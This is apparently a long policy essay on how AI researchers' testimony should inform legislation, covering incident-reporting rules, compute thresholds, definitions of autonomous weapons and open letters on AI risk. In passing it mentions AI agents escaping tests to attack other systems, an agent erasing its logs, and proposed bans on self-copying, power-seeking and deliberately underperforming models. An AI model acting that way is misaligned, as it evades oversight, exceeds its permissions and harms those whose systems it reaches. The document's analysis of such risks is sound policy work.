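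Credentials show what somebody is an expert in. The science writer Philip Ball, who criticised the coverage of Hubinger's estimate in Prospect, finds it odd that a 27-year-old junior researcher set off a political scramble with claims that others had made for years. Ball also quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She argues that reporters listen to people from the industry with amazement and either ignore the critics or give them a separate slot for sceptics. She wants many different kinds of expertise to counter the companies' power.

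Ball and Bender's complaint that technical researchers lack the relevant expertise is right about AI's social consequences. Training a neural network doesn't teach researchers how employers will respond to a cheaper substitute for clerks, or what happens to a democracy when a few companies control the technology that everyone uses. By Collins and Evans's standard, model builders have no special claim to attention on such matters. The complaint is weaker on the question of whether a model can deceive its testers, because building and testing models is the relevant experience there. Ball's article also relies on a forecast about AI when it treats extinction as a distraction from harms that are already happening, so his critics can ask what expertise supports his forecast.

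### Employment, equity and funding

Most people first judge an adviser's trustworthiness by the adviser's interests. Goldman cites a comparison of economic studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. The gap is large enough to make a reader ask who funded a study, but it does not prove that anyone distorted a result, because the companies may have chosen to sponsor studies of their more promising drugs.

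An AI researcher's most direct tie to a company is a salary. In an interview published by Bennett and Cuevas the week he announced he was leaving Google, Hinton told PBS that the company had not stopped him from speaking, but that people who work for a company tend to censor themselves because they think about the effect on it. The messages inside Anthropic support this. According to the Irish Times, one employee wrote of Coxon's posts, "It's what we've all been saying"; the difference was that Coxon had said it in public. An employee's public silence is therefore weak evidence that they see no danger.

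Anthropic and OpenAI both planned to sell shares to the public within a year, so employees who owned shares also had a financial reason not to alarm investors or invite strict laws. A warning from one of them goes against that interest, which usually makes testimony more believable.

But Ghaffary reports that critics have often dismissed such warnings as marketing, or as an attempt to get regulation that suits the leading companies. The explanation fits some warnings better than others. A chief executive may well attract customers and investors by calling AI extremely dangerous and his own company the most responsible builder. Coxon, however, accused Anthropic and OpenAI by name of gambling with people's lives, which seems unlikely to help either company sell its products.

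People outside the companies have interests too. LawZero answers to no shareholders, as Bengio points out, but it will raise money and hire staff more easily if governments think humans are close to losing control of AI. A professor may depend on a company for research grants or computing power, and a well-known sceptic would lose face by changing sides. Even Hinton had an investment in Cohere after he left Google.

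A committee should ask every witness the same questions about employment, shares and funding. In 2015 Representative Raúl Grijalva wrote to the employers of several researchers, including Pielke, who had testified about climate change, to ask who funded their work. Pielke answered that he had never taken money from a fossil-fuel company and had disclosed his funding when he testified. He believed that Grijalva had singled him out for his views. A disclosed interest also gives listeners a reason to check a claim, but it cannot show that the claim is false.

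Goldman thought that an expert's past record might be the best evidence, because laypeople can often check whether a prediction came true, even if only an expert could have made it. Hinton's record is mixed. He worked on neural networks for decades while most of his field doubted them, and he was right. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, since AI would read scans better than people within five years. AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals still employ radiologists, and many hospitals cannot find enough of them. He predicted the technology much better than its effect on the profession, as Ball and Bender would expect.

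Bengio says that for years he told himself catastrophic risks were remote. A critic could say he misjudged the subject once and may be doing so again. His admission also shows that he can change his mind, even at some disadvantage to himself.

### Evidence that only insiders have

The best reply to Ball and Bender is that people inside the companies see things outsiders can't. They work with unreleased models, read the records of failed tests and know which safeguards a team skipped to meet a deadline. The investor Roy Bahat told the Irish Times that researchers who had prided themselves on being even-handed were "now sounding terrified". If they are reacting to something they have seen, an outsider who waits for a published paper will learn of it late.

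This justifies listening closely to insiders about their models and their employers. It adds little to their authority on jobs or democracy, where the evidence is mostly outside the companies. Even on the models, a listener needs to know what the insider has observed. Another tester with the right access could check a report such as "This agent tried to erase its logs in four of our tests." A statement like "everyone here is frightened" is only evidence of the mood in the office. Coxon's best-known claim, that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, is likewise about insiders' state of mind, and it could be accurate yet give the public little information about the danger.

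Fear among researchers at frontier companies may also predate the evidence. Some joined because they already believed that AI would become extremely powerful, so a high level of concern among them partly reflects who applied. Resignations have the opposite effect. If many of the most worried researchers took Bengio's advice and left, silence from inside the companies would be even weaker evidence of safety than it is now.

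## Turning a hazard into a workable rule

Even if a committee believes everything an insider tells it about a dangerous model, it has no law to vote on until someone writes down who must do what, when, and how anyone will know whether they did. Mandatory incident reporting, one of the leading ideas in Congress, is a good example because it is modest and seems to have support in both parties. Turning "companies should report serious incidents" into a statute takes about eight decisions. Technical researchers can contribute to each, but they can settle very few alone.

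### Eight drafting decisions

The drafter starts with the harm and the steps that lead to it. Suppose AI agents break out of a test at one company and into another company's systems. The company that ran the test keeps the details private, and a competitor then runs a similar test with the same weakness. The harm is the second break-in, which happens because the competitor did not know about the first. An AI researcher can reconstruct how the agents got out, but security staff at the company they attacked have to add what the agents reached and what damage they did.

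Drafters who skip this step can end up regulating the wrong thing. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without scientific training asked chatbots about causing a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested four possible pathogens and explained how to produce them from synthetic DNA. The exercise contributed to proposals to register, license or ban language models. But Guha and colleagues, lawyers and computer scientists based mostly at Stanford, found much the same information on Wikipedia. Their comparison covers chatbots from 2023, so it cannot show what newer models add. Drafters still have to ask how much AI adds to the danger, and a biologist can judge better than an AI researcher how much a lack of information stops people from making a pathogen.

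The next decision is where to intervene. A biological attack takes information, a laboratory and materials, and a rule could apply to any of them. Guha and colleagues suggest that if open models multiply faster than capable laboratories and suppliers, controls on the laboratories and suppliers may work better than controls on the models. Rules about training can also apply to hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists limits built into chips, a global register of computing power, records of who has held each chip, and identity checks on buyers. An AI researcher can say which of these would stop a training run, while chip engineers and customs officers know which ones a smuggler could evade. An incident-reporting rule applies after one break-in and is meant to help prevent another.

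The rule must then name who has to act. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, write every policy option as a stakeholder plus an action, such as news publishers labelling content made with AI. This format ensures that every duty is assigned to someone, but the duty may still be unlawful. Members of the public gave an average rating of 5.8 out of 7 to the idea that the government should take legal action against news organisations that spread fake news, but the expert panel rated it "nonviable", meaning legally or technically infeasible. A duty to report AI incidents could fall on the developer, on the company that rents out the computers, or on the victim. To choose among them, a drafter needs a researcher's advice on who would notice an incident first and a lawyer's advice on whom Congress can regulate.

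A reporting rule needs to define which events must be reported and which companies must report them. "Serious incident" is too vague, because an agent that guesses a wrong password might or might not qualify. A researcher could suggest "any action on a computer system that the developer had no permission to use" and test that wording on last year's logs to see whether it would have produced ten reports or ten million. The agency reading the reports should say how many it can handle.

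A duty to report incidents is harder to enforce than most duties, because inspectors cannot tell from the filed reports which incidents were left out. The rule would probably need to make companies keep logs, give inspectors a right to read them and protect employees who speak up. Researchers can specify which logs would reveal a break-in, but they need to work with investigators who know how companies hide problems.

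The penalty for a breach also affects how a company behaves beforehand. A company may choose to pay a small fine rather than comply, but a severe penalty for the incident itself gives it a reason not to look for incidents. American aviation has partly addressed this problem since 1976 by letting pilots report their own mistakes to NASA. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it promptly. An AI law could likewise punish concealment more than the incident. Researchers have a small role here, mainly judging how plausibly a company could claim that it had noticed nothing. Enforcement lawyers and economists have to set the size of the penalty.

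Estimating cost takes people from several fields, and they may disagree. Barnett and colleagues, whose team includes specialists in policy, law, journalism and AI deployment, rated the cost of each option on a three-point scale and agreed only moderately. Side effects are easier to miss than costs. A large developer already has a security team that could write the reports, but a start-up might have to hire one. Large companies also have more reason than the public to lobby over the details, so a rule can end up protecting the firms it was meant to control. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) traces this argument to the economist George Stigler, who in 1971 treated such capture as the normal result of regulation.

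Finally, the drafter sets a date for revision. Carvão and colleagues describe the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, governments can still change its course but do not know what it will do. By the time they know, people depend on it and change is expensive. A drafter can let an agency adjust certain numbers in the rule, or make the whole rule expire unless Congress renews it, though opponents can then kill the rule by waiting. Researchers can say what evidence would show that a definition is out of date, and constitutional lawyers can say how much Congress may delegate.

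After all this, the rule might read as follows. Both the wording and the numbers are invented for illustration.

> The developer of any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations must report to the agency any action by that model on a computer system that the developer had no permission to use. The report is due within 72 hours of discovery. The developer must keep activity logs for one year and let the agency inspect them. Concealing such an action carries a fine of up to 2% of annual revenue. These duties expire after three years.

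A senator can form a view on 72 hours or 2% of revenue without much help, but would need more help to judge a figure of 10²⁶ operations.

### The arithmetic of a compute threshold

That figure is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, which engineers count in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. For a language model the usual approximation is

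C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training data. To process one token, the computer does about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Take a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token, with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

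C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵, and this model's total is 3.6 times that. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10²⁶, nearly three times the model's total. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California later put the same number into state law.

The two thresholds carried different duties. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains that a developer above the European threshold must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Above the American threshold, a company had to tell the government about its training plans, its security measures and the results of its safety tests. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that the two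 governments had different purposes, so the numbers did not need to match.

An Nvidia A100, a common training chip of the early 2020s, could do at most about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. Training the model with 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore take 19,000 of these chips ten weeks at full speed. Real chips run well below that speed, so training would need more chips or more time. At the rental prices that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, the final training run would cost about $25 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments.

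Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, think compute is the best available way to decide which models deserve a closer look. A company plans N and D before training, so it knows in advance whether the rule applies, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists. The count is the same whatever chips the company uses. A cloud provider can roughly check it from how many chips a customer rented and for how long, without seeing the model. And because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the leading language models have consistently used the most training compute, so new dangers will probably appear in such models first.

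However, compute measures risk only indirectly. More compute tends to make a model better at predicting text, better prediction tends to bring more abilities, and more abilities tend to bring more risk. Suppose each of these three relationships had a correlation of 0.8, and each quantity affected only the next. The correlation between compute and risk would then be 0.8³, or about 0.5. Nobody has measured these correlations, but the example shows how compute could be a poor measure of risk even if all three were high. Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a very crude proxy for risk.

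### Hooker's objections

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against the thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024). She complains that no government has justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over any other number. She also shows that small models have improved very quickly. In about two years, the best score on a public leaderboard among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from roughly 39% to 77%. She notes that Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, a model from Abu Dhabi with more than 20 times as many.

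That example weakens the case for compute thresholds less than it seems to, because it compares only parameters. Meta trained Llama, the smaller model, on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. By the formula, Llama took about a fifth as much compute as Falcon, rather than the twentieth that parameter counts alone suggest. The better model still used less compute, which supports Hooker.

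| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above the EU line of 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Falcon 180B | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | No |
| Mixture of experts, 400 billion parameters, 40 billion active, 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10²⁴ or 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Depends on how one counts |

The last row illustrates a better objection. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some parts of the network, so most parameters are idle at any moment. This model falls below the European threshold if only its 40 billion active parameters count, and above it if all 400 billion do. Hooker found that the policies did not say which to use. She would count all of them, since performance depends on every part, though the active count is closer to the amount of computation actually done. Either could serve as a legal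 definition, but if the rule lets companies choose, they will be tempted to pick the lower number.

She found a similar loophole in the American order's separate threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological data. A developer could keep biological data just under half of the training data and be subject only to the general threshold, which is a thousand times higher. At least one biological model had already exceeded the lower threshold by a factor of six without seeming more dangerous than earlier ones. Compute thresholds also ignore safety training, so the rule treats two models with the same FLOP count alike even if only one has learned to refuse dangerous requests.

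Hooker's employer, Cohere, had an interest in the argument because it competes with companies that train much larger models, and several of her examples of good small models are Cohere's own. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer based on her essay, also warns that thresholds could draw safety staff away from present harms. Still, anyone can check the arithmetic, and the loopholes exist regardless of Cohere's interest.

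Heim and Koessler accept many of these limits but think Hooker overlooks what a threshold is for. They would use compute only as a first filter. A company that crosses the threshold should have to notify the government and test its model, and the results should determine which safeguards it needs. European law already treats websites this way. A platform with 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess its risks, even though reaching that number doesn't itself make it dangerous. Heim and Koessler also argue that cruder measures should trigger lighter duties. Casper and his co-authors make a similar distinction in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. A badly chosen threshold for registration would at worst make some companies do unnecessary paperwork, but a ban on releasing a model needs much stronger justification.

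Hooker would replace the fixed number with a moving one that selects the top 5% to 10% of models each year on an index of several measures. Her precedent is the EU's poverty line, which moves with incomes because it is set at 60% of the median. A moving line would not go out of date as easily. But a company could not be sure before training whether the rule would apply, since that would depend on what its competitors released, and any test scores in the index would exist only after training. A moving line would also select the same share of models in a year when all of them were harmless. The fixed number is probably still better for duties that begin before training, but Hooker's index is better for those that begin at release.

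### What has weakened thresholds since

Developers now need less compute for the same ability. They can use a large "teacher" model to train a smaller "student", which may perform nearly as well while staying under the compute threshold. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that this may not be a way around the rules in Europe, because the AI Act also lets regulators classify a model by benchmarks and other indicators. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower task, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after the main training run can raise performance as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. At the low end, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP could perform like one at the European threshold.

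Fixed compute thresholds also cover more models each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects a median of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 above 10²⁶, with more added each year than the year before. A rule meant for a few giant companies would apply to many more developers, and its regulator would need more staff.

Computation at the time of use is a more basic problem. A model can work through a question at length, or make many attempts and keep the best. Generating one token takes about 2N operations, so our 400-billion-parameter model needs about 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for an answer of 10,000 tokens, less than a billionth of its training compute. A user could use 10,000 times that on a single hard problem and still be far below the threshold, which does not count this computation anyway. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) concludes that a model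 below the threshold could match one above it this way, though an older model may not make good use of 100,000 times more computation. A law could count this computation, but it would then depend on how customers use the model, which the developer may not know at release.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which it had released about six months earlier. OpenAI had put more of its effort into training after the main run. A regulator who ranked the two models by compute would have worried more about the weaker one. GPT-5 did not necessarily fall below any legal threshold, and Epoch expected the next generation to use more compute again. But the case counts against Heim and Koessler's advice to measure only the main run, which they gave because later training was usually so small. The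 preamble to the European Act, which says to include fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data, fits this case better.

### Who chooses the number

A researcher can measure how much compute went into a model, project how many models will exceed a given compute threshold, and test how well compute predicts dangerous abilities. These results don't determine where the threshold should be, just as knowing how far a car travels before it stops doesn't determine what the speed limit outside a school should be.

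Under projections for 2028, lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would add 84 models. Suppose testing each one costs $1 million, there is a 1% chance that a dangerous model is among them, and testing would prevent the disaster half the time. The lower threshold then costs $84 million and reduces the probability of disaster by half a percentage point, so it is worth the money if the disaster would cost more than about $17 billion. Researchers can debate the 1% chance and how often testing would work, but elected officials should decide whether to accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed dangers, and who should pay for the false alarms.

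Heim and Koessler report that the compute behind leading models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the gap between the two thresholds was only about 20 months of growth. Both thresholds are round powers of ten, which suggests that officials wanted simple numbers near the compute used for the largest models of the day and had not found a point at which danger begins.

Formal methods do not remove the judgement. Barnett and colleagues score sets of policies with a formula that in simplified form is

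F = αM − βC + γD,

where M is the expected reduction in harm, C is the cost (not compute here) and D is public support. When they gave all three equal weight, their program selected only a few cheap and popular measures. When they put the weight on reducing harm, it selected a long and varied list. The person running the program chooses α, β and γ. Even M is an estimate of how much less harmful a future would seem to members of the public, produced by a language model that imitates their ratings. The formula is useful mainly because it makes people write their priorities down, which is also how Carvão and colleagues defend their own scoring tool.

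### The military definition of autonomy

A poorly worded definition can undermine a rule as badly as a poorly chosen number. Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons at the United Nations for years, and much of the argument is about what the term covers. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) object to proposed definitions that depend on "full autonomy". One influential definition covers only systems that expand their abilities beyond human expectations without any human intervention. Few if any weapons in use do that, so a treaty with this definition could ban almost no existing weapons.

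Deployed systems are more mixed. Some drones that loiter over a battlefield and then crash into a target can switch between human approval and AI control during a mission. Some software only recommends targets to a commander, but it can still influence who is killed. Both fall outside "full autonomy". The American definition, by contrast, is too broad. It covers any system that can identify, select and attack targets without further human action, and critics say this could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles, which behave predictably and have been around for decades.

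Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose two tests based on what a system does. First, the system must depend on machine learning in a way that creates particular risks, such as mistaking targets in unfamiliar terrain. Second, the machine learning must contribute to decisions about lethal force, with or without a human in charge. A drone with AI targeting passes both tests, as does a program that advises on targets, but a naval mine fails the first.

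These tests are a real improvement, and writing them takes someone who knows how such models fail. But a manufacturer could say that machine learning assists its product without being necessary to it, and the first test works only if someone has already found the risks. The tests also don't help with verification, because an army that won't show its rivals the software in its drones can claim that a machine-learning system is an ordinary one. Military lawyers and arms inspectors would have to work on verification, and they may find that no government will agree to the access they need.

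### Technical, institutional and political feasibility

A draft rule can address a real harm and still require something impossible. Guha and colleagues call a proposal technically feasible if engineers have an agreed way of doing what it requires. A duty to watermark all AI output so that anyone can recognise it fails this test for text, because nobody has shown that text watermarks are reliable. A duty to make AI "fair" is difficult to apply because fairness has several mathematical definitions, some of which cannot all hold at once. For instance, if two groups repay loans at different rates, a lender generally cannot give its scores the same meaning in both groups and also make errors at the same rates in both. A duty to explain every prediction is even harder to meet, because explanation methods work poorly on the most advanced models, experts disagree about which method is right, and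 providing explanations may make a model less accurate.

Two sensible duties can also conflict. To check whether a hiring model discriminates by race, an auditor needs to know the applicants' race, but a privacy rule may stop the company from collecting it. Guha and colleagues call this value conflict and distinguish it from regulatory mismatch, in which a rule does not reduce the harm it is meant to address. Researchers are well placed to spot value conflict early, but it is not their job to decide which value should take priority.

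A rule is institutionally feasible if the government has the people, money and authority to enforce it. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a summary of the article for policymakers, says that licensing would need a dedicated agency, eligibility criteria and standards for testing before release, which would take months or years to set up. Hinton's proposal for an AI version of the Food and Drug Administration faces this difficulty and would also need a new statute. President Trump's order of June 2026 lets companies voluntarily share models with federal evaluators, but the Hoover Institution notes that the order rules out any reading of it as authority for mandatory licensing.

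*Position* (2024), by Anka Reuel and colleagues, argues that governments lack both the tools and the technical staff to turn goals into enforceable policy. Reuel, Ben Bucknall and many co-authors list the missing tools in a longer survey, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*. They sort the problems by the regulator's task, such as assessing a system, gaining access to it or verifying a claim, and by what the regulator has to examine, from data and chips to models and their use. Compute thresholds show why this research matters. A cloud provider can check how many chips a customer used, but when a developer owns its data centers, there is no outside provider to check, so the regulator must either trust the developer's number or find another way to verify it.

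Incident reporting does fairly well in this comparison. Guha and colleagues recommend it, along with government oversight of outside auditors, and advise against a new AI super-agency. They compare the alarm over AI with a scare around 2010 about home-made synthetic organisms, which came to little. That is weak support for their caution, because one false alarm does not show that the next is false, and OpenAI's agents have since attacked a real company. A government that waits to regulate until it has a competent agency may also never build one, because agencies mostly learn how to regulate by doing it.

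Guha and colleagues deliberately leave out politics. In the new Congress, a bill's prospects depend on three vote thresholds. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants the AI race to slow down, counts 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democratic representatives. If all of them voted for a bill, they would still need 4 Republican senators to pass it, and 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to override a veto.

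These numbers should affect what a researcher helps to draft. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could get 60 votes, but that it would at present probably have to be weakened a great deal to win enough votes to override a veto. He expects the widest support for measures such as protecting AI companies' models from Chinese theft, and sees signs that whistleblower protection, incident reporting and kill switches could also attract large majorities. These are one commentator's guesses, and nobody has counted the votes on an actual text. Still, there is a case for putting a reporting duty in a separate bill, so that it does not fail along with a slowdown that the president would veto.

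Congress can also attach a measure to a bill the president needs, such as the annual defence bill. Its committees can make companies answer questions under oath about how much compute they are using. Such a hearing could collect some of the information a reporting law would require, without a vote on the law.

Wiblin also urges people to draft good legislation now, because he expects another shocking incident to make Congress far more willing to act, and to act in a hurry. That seems right, since a bill that specialists have had months to criticise will probably have fewer mistakes than one written in a week. He predicts that the public will then call to "ban superintelligence". Anyone drafting that ban would have to choose between a definition that covers nothing anyone has built and one that covers too much, a choice that military negotiators have not settled.

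### Faults to look for in a draft

| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| No mechanism | The sponsor cannot name a past or plausible incident and say at which step the rule would have stopped it. |
| Wrong point of intervention | Everyone could comply and the harm could still happen in the same way. |
| No one bears the duty | The text says that models "shall be tested" and does not say by whom. |
| Ambiguous measure | Two engineers apply the rule to the same model and get answers on opposite sides of the line. |
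| Crude measure, heavy duty | Crossing a compute threshold is enough to ban a model, with no test of what it can do. |
| Empty or overfull definition | Applied to a list of systems now in use, it covers none of them or nearly all. |
| Impossible duty | Nobody can demonstrate the required method on a current model. |
| Conflicting duties | A company's lawyer cannot say how to obey two of the clauses at once. |
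| No means of checking | The bill gives no agency the staff, the budget or the right to see the records. |
| Penalty for honesty | A company that looks for problems and reports them does worse than one that never looks. |
| Hidden value judgement | The sponsor says "the science" chose the number, and no scientist can show how. |
| No way to revise | Changing one technical figure would take another act of Congress. |
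| Missing votes | The bill needs to survive a veto, and its sponsors cannot name 11 Republican senators who would support it. |

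## How specific a joint proposal should be

A researcher who drafts a rule alone can correct each of those faults as soon as someone points it out, but when several hundred researchers make a joint proposal, every correction gives some of them a reason to withdraw their names.

Suppose 1,000 researchers agree that a hazard is serious, but each time a clause is added to their statement, a fifth of those still on the list withdraw. After five clauses, 328 remain (1,000 × 0.8⁵). If instead the same 200 people object to all five clauses, 800 remain. The number lost therefore depends on how much the objections overlap, which organisers rarely know until they circulate a draft. It also matters who withdraws, because a legislator will probably notice the absence of one company's chief scientist more than the absence of a hundred students.

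A proposal's level of detail is separate from its strength. "Ban superintelligence" is a strong demand with almost no detail, whereas "keep activity logs for one year" is specific but mild. People refuse to sign because they object to the detail or to the strength, and it is seldom clear from the history of open letters on AI which one mattered.

### The two statements of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, organised the pause letter of March 2023. The signatories wanted all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and imposed by governments if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The proposal specified who should stop, what they should stop and for how long. But nobody can be sure before training whether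 a model will be more powerful than GPT-4, and the signatories proposed no way of checking.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense at the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks what anyone would have done with the extra months, though the signatories had proposed using them to write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. He objects that the models of 2023 could barely act as agents or deceive anyone, so researchers would have learned little from them about the dangers of later systems.

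No leading laboratory paused. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* concludes that the letter had no effect on the industry's pace. That seems right, though nobody can observe what 2023 would have been like without it.

Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a 22-word, one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement does not assign any action to a particular person or institution. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

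The organisers deliberately kept the statement short. In a preamble quoted in AlterNet's *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter*, they explained that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement might overcome this. They also wanted to create common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too. A researcher who privately fears extinction may keep quiet because she expects her colleagues to laugh, and they may keep quiet for the same reason. A public list of names can end that silence even if the statement contains no policy, so extra detail would only have done harm for this purpose.

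Within about five months, President Biden signed his executive order on AI, and 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England. ChatGPT had also become one of the fastest-growing products in history, so officials had other reasons to act.

### Red lines and a ban on superintelligence

In September 2025 more than 200 people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on limits for AI, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. According to CoinGeek's *Over 200 leaders, experts demand global 'red lines' for AI use*, they chose that date because delay would leave less room for effective action and make cross-border harm more likely.

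The signatories did not say what the limits should be. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* points out that many of them had already signed a statement calling for bans on AI systems that copy themselves on their own, seek power, carry out cyberattacks autonomously or deliberately do badly in tests. The organisers could have listed at least those four lines. Leaving them out probably made it easier for ten Nobel laureates, former heads of state and Chinese scientists to sign together, but it left governments with no specific limit to apply. A government that had adopted the line on cyberattacks would have had to say, after the Hugging Face attack, whether OpenAI had crossed it.

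Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei each backed one of the 2023 statements but did not sign the Red Lines call. Jackson (2025), in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late*, emphasizes that the call asked for binding rules. That would explain why Altman and Amodei did not sign, since they had backed only the single-sentence statement. It explains Musk's absence less well, because the pause letter he signed also asked governments to step in.

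Transformer expected the call to change little because of American opposition. By early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement the signatories wanted.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published another statement, backed by more than 1,000 experts and public figures. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". The statement sets conditions for ending the ban, which few open letters attempt, but it doesn't specify who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus or what would count as public support. A committee could reasonably ask whether Yann LeCun's dissent would prevent a consensus in either direction.

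Even the signatories read the statement differently. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, told reporters that it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures, which may have surprised anyone who signed because they wanted a ban. Some members of Congress demanded a ban nearly a year later, but by then they had more recent reasons, including the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation.

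### Seven proposals compared

Three proposals in 2026 came from people closer to the work. On 28 July, employees of frontier companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking for the tools to slow AI development. In September, Amodei set out a three-step plan in his essay. On 13 October, about 400 scientists asked for stricter isolation of AI models that can carry out cyberattacks.

| Proposal | What it asks | Of whom | When it applies | Means of checking |
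|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Laboratories, or else governments | At once, for at least six months | "Verifiable", with no method |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Make the risk of extinction a global priority | Nobody in particular | No date or trigger | None |
| Red Lines, September 2025 | Agree on limits for AI, not listed | Governments | By the end of 2026 | Enforcement, with no method |
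| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Ban development of superintelligence | Nobody in particular | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | None |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Develop tools for slowing AI development | US government | Tools now, slowing only if needed | Left to the tools |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Outside evaluators, common limits, talks with authoritarian states | Companies, then governments | Evaluators at once, the rest as far as others agree | Evaluators working inside companies |
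| Scientists' letter, October 2026 | Isolate models, report failures, create an international body | Organisations that develop, deploy or test the models, and governments | Isolation at once | Compulsory incident reports |

Amodei is the only one to name the people who would do the checking, and he did not need anyone else's signature.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The July signatories asked Washington to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested the political climate might explain it, since the Trump administration had spent two months restricting some frontier models with few rules or explanations.

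The open letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The programmer Simon Willison later reported on his blog that he had counted 1,324. Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, compared the number of signatories from each company with the number of people who list it as their employer on LinkedIn. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reproduced the results in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

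| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures as a share of profiles | 9.8% | 3.3% | 1.9% |
| Signatures | 546 | 350 | 199 |
| LinkedIn profiles | 5,567 | 10,473 | 10,219 |

These percentages are easy to misread because the LinkedIn totals include people who have left without updating their profiles, as well as salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, whom the organisers had less reason to approach. If a third of Anthropic's profiles belong to people who build or test models, and only they signed, the share among them would be about 29%. Trask searched the web page for "Google / DeepMind" signatories, so the Google DeepMind figure may also include people who work elsewhere in Google, which has far more than 10,000 employees.

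The differences between companies are no more reliable as a measure of opinion. Amodei and several of his co-founders signed, so an Anthropic employee could sign at little risk. Google did not immediately comment on the letter and Meta declined to, according to 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. A person who didn't sign may have disagreed, worried about a manager's reaction or never seen the letter. The list does show that many senior people were willing to be named, including OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer.

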